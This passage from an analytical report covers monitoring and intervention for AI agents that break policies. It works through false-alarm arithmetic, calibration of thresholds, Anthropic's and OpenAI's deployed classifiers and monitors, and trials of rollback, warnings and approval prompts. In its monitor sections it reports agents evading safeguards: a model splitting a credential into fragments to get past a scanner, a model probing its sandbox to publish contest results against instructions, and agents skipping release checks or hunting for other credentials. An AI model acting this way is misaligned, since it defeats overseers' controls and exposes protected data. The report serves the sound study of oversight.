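| 3% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.68 |

So 2,000 runs would be enough to find even a weak signal, provided that agents break the rule in at least a tenth of them. Researchers can design tasks with violation rates that high. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to shrink a collection of records below a size limit, which was possible only by deleting records under a legal hold. Four models each attempted this task and two similar ones, 16 times per task in each condition, and code checked for violations. The agents broke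 a rule in 29.2% of runs normally and in 58.3% when the software kept telling them to finish the job.

These averages do not show how often the same model both broke and kept the rule on the same task, which must be known for a within-task comparison. The researchers did not test any early predictor, and no published study appears to have tested one for rule-breaking across repeated runs of an identical task. Even if a predictor worked on tasks like these, it might not forecast accidental violations. An agent that deletes protected records to meet a limit is under visible pressure, whereas the agent in the email run might not notice the names in its summary.

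## False alarms in theory and in deployed monitors

Agents probably violate policies far less often in ordinary work than on research tasks designed to provoke violations. When violations are that rare, nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false, even if the monitor did well in a study.

### Precision when violations are rare

Dhodapkar and Pishori's Markov monitor detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 ended in a violation, the monitor would probably flag it, but it would also flag about 118 of the 999 harmless runs. The operator would have about 119 alerts to examine, and only one would be correct, a precision of 0.8%.

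For a base rate *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*).

The table applies this formula to 100,000 runs. The first row uses the base rate in the monitor's own test set.

| Runs that end in a violation | Violations flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 49,981 | 5,572 | 90% |
| 8% | 7,576 | 10,856 | 41% |
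| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 11,788 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 11,800 | 0.008% |

At any base rate, an alert from this monitor multiplies the odds of a violation by 94.7/11.8, or about eight. That is useful if the odds were already close to even, but it only turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of 8 to 999. Even if the monitor caught every violation, its precision at a base rate of one in 1,000 would rise only from 0.80% to 0.84%. For half of its alerts to be correct at that base rate, it could flag only about one harmless run in 1,050.

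Developers need many harmless runs to show that a monitor meets such a standard. If none of 3,000 harmless runs triggers an alert, they can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The Markov monitor's test set had only 34. The monitor's 11.8% false-alarm rate may also not carry over to a real company, because the type of task alone could explain its results. If half of a company's harmless runs involved messages or customer data, the monitor might flag about half of all harmless runs.

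Newer language models are better at recognising misconduct, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on complete logs of agent runs that people had already labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. If one run in 1,000 contained sandbagging, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be correct.

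Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but look extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate is possible because an operator who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If an auditor with *d* = 80% and *f* = 5% flags 8% of runs, about 4% of runs contain sandbagging, though this calculation doesn't identify which ones. The correction stops working when misconduct is very rare. At one case in 1,000, the auditor would flag 5.075% of runs, compared with 5% if there were no cases, and a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate would hide the difference.

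### Checking at every step

A live monitor usually checks a run many times, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless run of 50 steps triggers at least one with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

If a monitor checks every step and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is 9.6% for ten steps and 87% for 200. A monitor that stopped the run at every alert would stop about two in five harmless 50-step runs.

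Checks on the same run are rarely independent, so a false-alarm rate per step gives only a wide range for the rate per run. With a 1% rate per step and 50 steps per run, the share of harmless runs with a false alarm could be anywhere from 1%, if the same runs trigger an alert at every step, to 50%, if every false alarm falls in a different run. Per-step and per-run rates should therefore not be compared directly.

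Developers can make each check stricter. In a 50-step run, allowing a false alarm on only 0.02% of steps (1% divided by 50) keeps the share of runs with a false alarm at or below 1%, no matter how errors at different steps are related. But each alarm then requires much stronger evidence, so the monitor catches fewer violations or catches them later.

### Thresholds from conformal calibration

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of monitor. In ProbGuard's driving tests, the false-alarm rate went from zero to 100% as the threshold rose from 30% to 70%. Conformal calibration provides a threshold with a guarantee, so the threshold doesn't have to be guessed.

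The developer collects *n* harmless runs that played no part in training, records the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm budget α, the threshold is the score in position

*k* = (*n* + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up.

A new harmless run then has at most an α chance of scoring above the threshold at any point in the run. If the new run comes from the same source as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking, and at most a fraction α of those places are above the threshold. The guarantee accounts for repeated checking because the method uses the highest score in each run.

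*PrefixGuard* set its web-browsing threshold with this method, using a 10% false-alarm budget and 136 successful runs in place of harmless ones. The formula gives 137 × 0.9 = 123.3, which rounds up to 124, so the threshold is the 124th-lowest score. A new run's score can fall in any of 137 places among the 136 existing scores, and 13 of those places are above the threshold. The expected false-alarm rate is therefore 13/137, or 9.5%.

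The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of runs the developer might have collected, so with one particular set of 136, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 15%. A stricter false-alarm budget requires more harmless runs, at least 999 for a budget of 0.1% and at least 99,999 for one in 100,000. With fewer runs than the minimum, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the monitor can never raise an alert.

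The guarantee also averages over types of task. If a tenth of a company's harmless runs involve customer records, a monitor could flag all of them and still stay within a 10% limit on false alarms. The people who work with customer records would find it useless. Calibrating each type of task separately would solve this, but would require a set of harmless runs for each type.

Conformal calibration assumes that new runs resemble old ones closely enough that their order doesn't matter, a property called exchangeability. A new model, a new tool, longer tasks, or monitor interventions that change what agents do next can all break this assumption. Even small changes can matter. In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, a threshold meant to limit the false alarm rate to 10% produced a rate of 18.7%.

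Ashok and May used a related method to target 90% precision instead of a false-alarm rate. When they tried to predict whether a model would follow a specified output format, no confidence threshold met the target on one of three datasets, so the probe never gave a forecast there. On the other two, its forecasts were right at least 84% of the time, so the target did not always hold even on similar data. A threshold set for precision is also less reliable than one set for false alarms, because precision falls when violations become rarer. A probe calibrated on data with many violations would miss its target in ordinary use even if harmless runs looked exactly the same.

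### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Another statistical remedy for repeated checking is to keep a running score of the evidence. Suppose a monitor labels each step "suspicious" or "ordinary", and 5% of steps are labeled suspicious in harmless runs and 20% in violating runs. The score starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after each suspicious step and by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 after each ordinary one.

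In a harmless run, the number stays the same on average, because 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 1. It may still rise for a while by chance, but the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, according to a theorem the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. An operator who raises an alert when the number reaches 100 will therefore do so in at most 1% of harmless runs. This limit holds even if the operator checks after every step and does not know how long the run will be.

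Limiting false alarms this way slows detection. In a violating run, the number takes at least 33 steps on average to reach 100. In the email run it could not reach 100, since even three suspicious steps would bring it only to 4³ = 64. With a 5% false-alarm budget, the alert would come at 20, which still takes three suspicious steps, and the third is the email itself. Stronger evidence at each step would speed up detection, but the studies of repeated runs found very little evidence early on.

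The guarantee requires that, at every step of a harmless run, the chance of a suspicious step is at most 5% given everything that has happened so far. An average of 5% is not enough. Suppose a tenth of harmless runs are server repairs, in which half the steps are suspicious, and the other runs have no suspicious steps. The average is still 5%, but during server repairs the number would typically pass 100 after about eight steps. The monitor would stop nearly all of these repairs, so its false-alarm rate would be close to 10% instead of 1%.

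Conformal calibration would handle the server repairs correctly, because it uses the scores of whole runs without modeling individual steps. But it offers no protection if runs become longer than those in the calibration set. A sequential test could complement it by accumulating evidence from the monitor's alerts over thousands of runs and warning the operator when the alert rate has risen above the limit set during calibration.

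### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, though some actions skip the review, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The default rules cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and bypassing review, so the classifier enforces a policy rather than predicting task failure.

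A permission request is in effect an alert with very low precision, and people stop paying attention to such alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

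The testers were not working on their own projects, so real developers might be more careful. The experiment also measured only detection, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The best figures on false alarms come from Anthropic's evaluation in March 2026, which the blog gu-log (2026) summarises. The classifier has two stages, and the second can allow actions that the first flagged.

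| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also let through about 11% of the real overreaching actions that the first stage had caught, and 4% of the synthetic leaks. If one call in 1,000 overreached, the second stage would raise precision from about 1% to 17%. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate on real actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

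The 0.4% is a rate per action. If errors were independent, 18% of harmless sessions with 50 calls would have at least one false alarm, compared with 99% for the first stage alone. A false alarm does not usually end the session. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. The user therefore reviews the hardest cases, and the classifier can remain usable at a higher false-alarm rate than a monitor that shuts down the whole run.

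Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded each one for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and found it in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

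Anthropic had changed the classifier since March, but its August article, updated in October, does not give a false-alarm rate. It also omits the number of actions reviewed and the overall share blocked. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had a block in about 10% of its sessions. This figure combines correct blocks with false alarms, so it cannot show that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, although Anthropic presents it as evidence of this. At the March rate, 26 independent checks per session would cause a false alarm in 10% of sessions, even if no agent did anything wrong.

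### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI has published more about how much it monitors than about how often its monitor is wrong. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, by March 2026 it had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and security incident team reviewed these alerts. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

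These figures put an upper limit on false alarms, because the false-alarm rate at that severity cannot be higher than the alert rate. Even with only 10 million trajectories, 1,000 alerts would be a rate of one in 10,000. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 11.8% would have flagged more than a million trajectories. Much less is known about misses. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only the violations they notice, which are probably the easiest to detect.

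The system reviewed actions after the agent had taken them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can intervene during a run. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after the model worked around several restrictions. Before restoring access, the company added the monitor, which reads the whole trajectory for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

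OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and the company gives no counts. It describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but doesn't publish how many there were before or after.

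By October, the internal system had several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and by auditing current internal traffic. OpenAI's stated aim is to let people intervene before an incident escalates, which requires fast detection but not necessarily a forecast.

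Monitoring works differently for outside customers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its developer documentation, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Depending on how the customer's software connects to the model, the system can stop the conversation, only send an alert, or not monitor it. The customer has to investigate flags, and OpenAI warns that a flag does not prove that anyone broke a rule.

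A false alarm can do more damage here than inside OpenAI, because the documentation describes no general way to resume a stopped conversation. An agent that had worked for hours would have to start again or continue from whatever the customer had saved. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but the documentation gives no rate for either.

Reviewing alerts can also be expensive when runs are long. Hall and Thompson describe how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR relied on AI models to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis. It still warned that the models might have made errors it had not caught. Few alerts would need that much work, but a company with thousands of false alarms could not review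 each one thoroughly.

### Checking an action just before it runs

The Claude Code classifier's task is easier than a forecaster's because the agent has already proposed the action. In Fayyazi and colleagues' comparison of runs from the same template, AUROC rose from 0.58 when the decisive fact appeared to 0.94 just before the action. By then, a monitor can look up the recipient of an email or the owner of a server.

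Such facts often decide whether an action breaks a rule. Uploading code can be routine if it goes to a team's private repository but a leak if the same code goes to a public one, so Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination first. It also receives information about what a command would affect if the command could discard unsaved work. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, Anthropic added more context of this kind, and the classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report how the change affected false alarms.

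A late check also needs fewer judgements than a forecaster, which has to score every step. A check for leaks only has to score actions that send data out. If a 50-step run contains two outgoing messages and each judgement has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2% for the leak check and 39.5% for the forecaster.

Some violations happen with almost no warning. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a confidential report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Until the upload failed, the run would have looked like ordinary work. To forecast the violation before then, a monitor would have had to flag any agent that was about to upload a confidential report.

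But a check on single actions fails when no single action does the damage. Suppose an agent is allowed to look up individual customers through an outside service, and it looks up 1,000 of them one at a time. Each request is normal, and if a monitor detects the pattern after 600, the details of 600 customers have already left the company. A fixed limit of 50 customers per run would let a late check block the 51st request, but someone would have to think of that limit in advance, and it would also stop legitimate jobs that need 60 lookups. For the household agent that leaves the stove on, there is no final action to block.

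An agent can also split a forbidden action into permitted parts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked a command because it contained an access credential. The model then wrote the credential as two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran, so the whole credential never appeared in the text the scanner checked. The model's reasoning included an explicit plan to get around the scanner. A monitor that read the whole trajectory could have found both the block and the plan.

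In another of OpenAI's cases, the trajectory gave an hour of warning before the violation. OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public programming contest only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent that hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, then found one and published its results.

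That hour was lead time, although searching for a way out of the sandbox was arguably already a violation. A monitor would also have had to distinguish the search from ordinary troubleshooting, in which agents often test what their environment allows. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to set a series of new records.

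## Trials of intervening on a forecast

An alert can prevent a violation only if someone acts on it, and each way of acting has a drawback when the alert is wrong. Suppose a monitor raises an alert in the email run just after the agent saves the summary. The operator could respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What happens in the email run | Cost if the summary contained no personal data |
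|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The agent never sends the summary | The consultant gets nothing |
| Undo and retry | The software deletes the file and the agent writes a new one | Extra computation, and the new summary may be worse |
| Warn the agent | A message says that personal data may be about to leave | The agent may abandon a correct plan |
| Ask a person | An employee reads the summary before the agent continues | A delay, and less attention to the next request |
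| Narrow the agent's permissions | The agent can no longer email outsiders | The agent does everything except deliver the summary |

Undoing an action works only while the software can still reverse it, so it has to happen before an irreversible step such as sending an email. The agent can also start the undoing itself. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. This can help only if the agent notices the problem.

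### A trial of rollback and warnings

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested two of these responses on task failure rather than rule-breaking. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent would fail its task. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks not used in training. When the critic estimated the chance of failure in a live run at above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback) or kept the action and added a warning. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

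The table shows the share of tasks that three agents completed. HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from several articles, GAIA contains research tasks that need web browsing and other tools, and ALFWorld is a simulated household.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No intervention | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
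| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Intervention never helped on HotPotQA or GAIA, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by at least 25 percentage points on each. The largest gain was 2.8 points, from warning Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed. The evidence for that gain is modest. Its *p*-value is 0.014, which would rise to 0.056 if it has not already been corrected for the four variants tested.

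All the losses on HotPotQA came from tasks that the agent would have solved within its first two steps. One task was to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer immediately, but the critic intervened, the agent started searching, and the search triggered more interventions. The agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

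Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to being interrupted matters more than the critic's accuracy. Their own figures suggest that the critic was less accurate in use than its AUROC implies. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 without a critic, yet the critic intervened at least three times in 78. It must have raised false alarms in at least 36 of the 58 tasks that the agent had solved without it, a false-alarm rate of 62% or more. In a separate comparison, the agent completed 51% of tasks with the critic's interventions and 49% with about as many interventions at random steps.

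They also estimated what would happen if the software intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. Success on HotPotQA would rise by just 4.0 to 7.7 points, so they conclude that better prediction has little to offer. But for MiniMax-M2.1, perfect prediction would turn a loss of about 26 points into a gain of 4, so most of the benefit of accurate alerts would come from preventing harm.

Running each task twice and always picking the better result would gain more, between 6.7 and 11 points. This rarely suits policy violations, because choosing the second run does not undo a violation in the first, such as emailing customers' data to a consultant.

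### When intervention raises the success rate

Vasudev and colleagues derive a simple rule by running the same tasks with and without intervention. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention. Let *r*, the recovery rate, be the share of those failures that turn into successes with intervention. Let *d*, the disruption rate, be the share of the original successes that turn into failures. Then

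change in success rate = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*.

The change is positive when *p* · *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *d*, which rearranges to

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

They estimated these rates for Qwen-3-8B in a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks. Rollback turned 12% of failures into successes and 56% of successes into failures, so the threshold failure rate is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks without help, so intervention is justified under the rule despite the high disruption rate. The expected gain in success rate is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points.

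The pilot did gain 4.7 points, but that result was guaranteed because *p*, *r* and *d* came from the same runs. The full evaluation on 202 tasks is a better test. In it, rollback gained 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on whether the researchers had recalibrated the critic's scores, so the pilot was right about the direction of the effect but overestimated its size.

The pilot also had few successes for rollback to disrupt. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, of which 16 succeeded, and rollback disrupted nine of those 16. With so few cases, the true disruption rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%, which would put the threshold between 73% and 87%.

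Chance also inflates both *r* and *d*. An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once without any intervention, and the method counts such changes as recoveries and disruptions, although they cancel out in the overall change. If an intervention had no effect, chance recoveries and disruptions would be equally common, and the calculated threshold would equal the agent's failure rate. Running the agent twice without intervention would show how much of each rate is due to chance.

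The monitor's accuracy affects both *r* and *d* in the rule. The recovery rate, *r*, is the detection rate multiplied by the share of flagged failures that the response rescues. The disruption rate, *d*, is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of wrongly flagged runs that the response spoils. An operator can therefore improve the balance with a better monitor or a gentler response.

### When a violation costs more than a lost task

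The rule gives equal weight to rescuing a task and spoiling one. That is reasonable for task failure, but a company may accept losing several summaries to prevent one leak. The rule can be extended to use unequal weights, although Vasudev and colleagues do not do this.

Let *p* now be the base rate of violations, *r* the share of violations that the intervention prevents, and *d* the share of harmless runs that it spoils. Suppose that preventing one violation is worth *L* completed tasks. The average benefit per run is

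*p* · *L* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*,

which is positive when

*p* > *d* / (*d* + *L* · *r*).

With *L* = 1, this is the original rule. If the software halts every run that Dhodapkar and Pishori's Markov monitor flags, *r* is the monitor's detection rate, 0.947, and *d* is its false-alarm rate, 0.118. At one violation in 1,000 runs, halting pays only if

*L* > (0.999 × 0.118) / (0.001 × 0.947) ≈ 125.

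Using the same alert threshold for every rule is a poor choice, even if the monitor is equally accurate on all of them. A company might well give up 125 feedback summaries to avoid leaking its customers' addresses, but it would not do so to stop an agent from skipping a required greeting.

If a violation would be serious enough, the company should not give the agent the task. Halting on alerts still lets 5.3% of violations through. Withholding the task would prevent those too, but the company would lose all the work that still gets completed under halting. The table compares these options at different base rates.

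| Runs that end in a violation | Halting on alerts beats no monitor if *L* exceeds | Not using the agent beats halting if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.4 | 190 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 125 | 16,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,500 | 1.7 million |

These figures count every harmless run as a completed task. If the agent completed the task in only half of those runs, each value of *L* would halve. The figures also assume that the monitor's error rates would hold in ordinary work.

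A forecast is less useful to a company that already checks actions just before they run. In Anthropic's March tests, its classifier caught 83% of real actions that went beyond the user's request. If a similar check missed 17% of violations, the base rate of remaining violations would drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,900. Halting on the forecast would then require an *L* of about 730 instead of 125, assuming the forecaster is as likely to catch the violations the check misses as any others.

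The required *L* depends on the ratio *d*/*r*, so a gentler response can lower it. In ProbGuard's household tests, that ratio was about 0.9 when the strictest monitor stopped the agent and 0.3 when it issued warnings, so warnings would be worthwhile at a third of the *L*. The extension also explains why preventing leaks may not need predictions as accurate as those needed to save tokens by stopping early, since a correct alert is worth much more when it prevents a leak than when it saves tokens.

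### What blocking does to the rest of the task

Many systems block single actions and leave the agent to find another way to finish. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. It calls the "verifier tax" the most consequential finding from a single study. In that study, a verifier stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks without breaking a rule. The review attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes. It rates the certainty of the finding as very low because no other group has replicated it.

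*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with 2,970 runs in total. In one version, the agent acted freely. In another, a planner chose the next move and a verifier with a copy of the policy checked each action. When the verifier rejected an action, it returned a criticism and the agent could revise the action. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposed action ran anyway.

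| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

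Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking cannot have caused the low figures. Overall completion barely changed. The clear drawback was higher token use. A version whose verifier had no copy of the policy used about as many tokens, so most of the increase came from planning and checking every step.

The evidence that blocking led the agents to try other unsafe actions is also weak. In Sah and colleagues' main example, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, and the agent looked up an invented "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which the simulated system accepted. That run had no verifier, so nothing had been blocked. In the 28 runs where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, which suggests the agent was repeating its mistake. In most other cases, the verifier accepted the agent's next proposal, which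 may have been safe or may have broken a rule the verifier did not check.

Sah and colleagues report that agents completed the task in at most about 21% of runs after an intervention, and in far fewer of the smaller model's retail runs. But these agents rarely completed tasks anyway. Across both models, the success rate was 21.3% in runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% in runs with only a rejection, and 7.7% in runs with both.

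Agents sometimes look for a way around an obstacle. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. When a check stopped one agent from releasing software, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent met a login error and began searching files for other credentials. Similarly, OpenAI's model split a credential into fragments to get past a scanner. These cases show that the problem occurs, but not how often. Dantas and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that training data rarely contains blocked actions, so a block puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes.

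Blocking a forbidden action can also help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) placed short programs in front of an agent's tools to check each proposed action against the rules and the current database. This raised both safety and task success. Task success rose because the benchmark's tools would otherwise carry out forbidden changes, which damaged the records and made the task impossible to complete.

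The feedback an agent receives when it is blocked may matter as much as the block itself. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, the agent tried to change a booking before checking who the customer was. The verifier identified the missing check, and the agent asked for the passport number or for an email address and postcode, then completed the task safely. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested specific feedback on agents that had received ambiguous instructions and tended to guess the missing details. Specific feedback reduced wrongful blocks to 2.9%, less than a third of the rate with generic feedback, and raised the success rate to 22.1%. On unfamiliar tasks, the success rate stayed near 2% regardless of the feedback.

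More detailed warnings do not always help. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without intervention. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The models wrote these explanations in response to a critic that was often wrong, whereas the airline verifier had identified a real omission.

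### Matching the response to the risk

Several systems stop the agent only when the danger is clear and use a milder response when the risk is moderate. *DreamGuard* (2026) can allow, hold or block an action, and it holds one when the evidence is uncertain or when risk has built up over several steps. When a verdict is uncertain, *SafeHarness* (2026) runs a second check on whether the action came from the user or from a hidden instruction. If it came from a hidden instruction, the software blocks it and returns the agent to its last checkpoint. At the level just below blocking, *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) requires the agent to justify the action, reduce its scope where possible, and ask the user before touching sensitive data or outside accounts. In the email run, the agent might keep the summary but remove the names.

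Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, provide the most detailed figures on when to ask. Their guard reads the task, the steps so far and the proposed action, and assigns probabilities to three decisions: execute, ask and refuse. If "refuse" is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

*q* = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and lets the action run only if *q* reaches a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.50 for execute, 0.30 for ask and 0.20 for refuse, *q* is 0.625. The guard would ask at a threshold of 0.68 and execute at 0.50. The threshold that gave the fewest errors was 0.38 for a customer-support system and 0.78 for a password manager.

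At the 0.68 threshold, the guard asked about 5.05% of actions that should have run without a question and failed to ask about 4.96% of those that needed one. On an email service left out of training, the rates were 16.5% and 7.7%. A run with 20 routine actions would produce about one needless question on services used in training and three on the email service. Chen and colleagues scored the guard on recorded actions, and no user answered its questions. The results measure how well the guard matched labels that language models made and the researchers checked, but not whether asking prevented harm or how much work it delayed.

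Asking a person to approve an action helps only if they read the request. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers rejected six of those. Adding routine human approval to the classifier would have caught about 5% of what it missed. People may pay more attention to rarer and broader questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action, though plans may also contain more to disagree with.

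Too many questions can also lead users to switch the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that many products offer an "always allow" button, and that each click expands what the agent may do without asking, either temporarily or permanently. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

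Claude Code's auto mode, which is in daily use, has graded responses. Each block comes with a reason and an instruction not to work around it, and repeated blocks end the run if no user is there to take over. For suspicious web pages and files, the software only adds a warning. At the other extreme, the classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the company, whatever the user has said.

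Anthropic's account of the classifier's mistakes suggests that asking the user would be most useful when it is unclear whether they have agreed to a dangerous action. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not expect it to overwrite the project's history, and could settle the question in seconds if asked. Anthropic has not published a trial that compares asking in such cases with blocking the action, and ProbGuard's comparison of warnings with stopping used a single response for every alert.

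The mildest response to a forecast is to wait. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working on computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help. Half of the corrections on desktop tasks took no more than two steps, and half of those on web tasks took no more than three. An operator who intervened immediately would often interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself. *AgentTether* (2026) reduces such interruptions by spacing out its interventions, limiting their number and choosing the least disruptive one.

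Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to judge, when an agent made an error, whether it would recover. In the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 72% of the errors the predictor flagged as lasting did last, and it caught 64% of all lasting errors. If someone had intervened on every error in that test, only about 37% of the interventions would have been necessary. The researchers did not intervene, so they could not measure whether doing so would have made more tasks succeed.

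Most of their errors were ones an agent can correct later, such as typing in the wrong field. An agent that has just copied names into a summary might also notice and remove them, but it could instead email the summary on the next step. Restricting its permissions during the wait would give it time to correct the summary while preventing it from sending the data.
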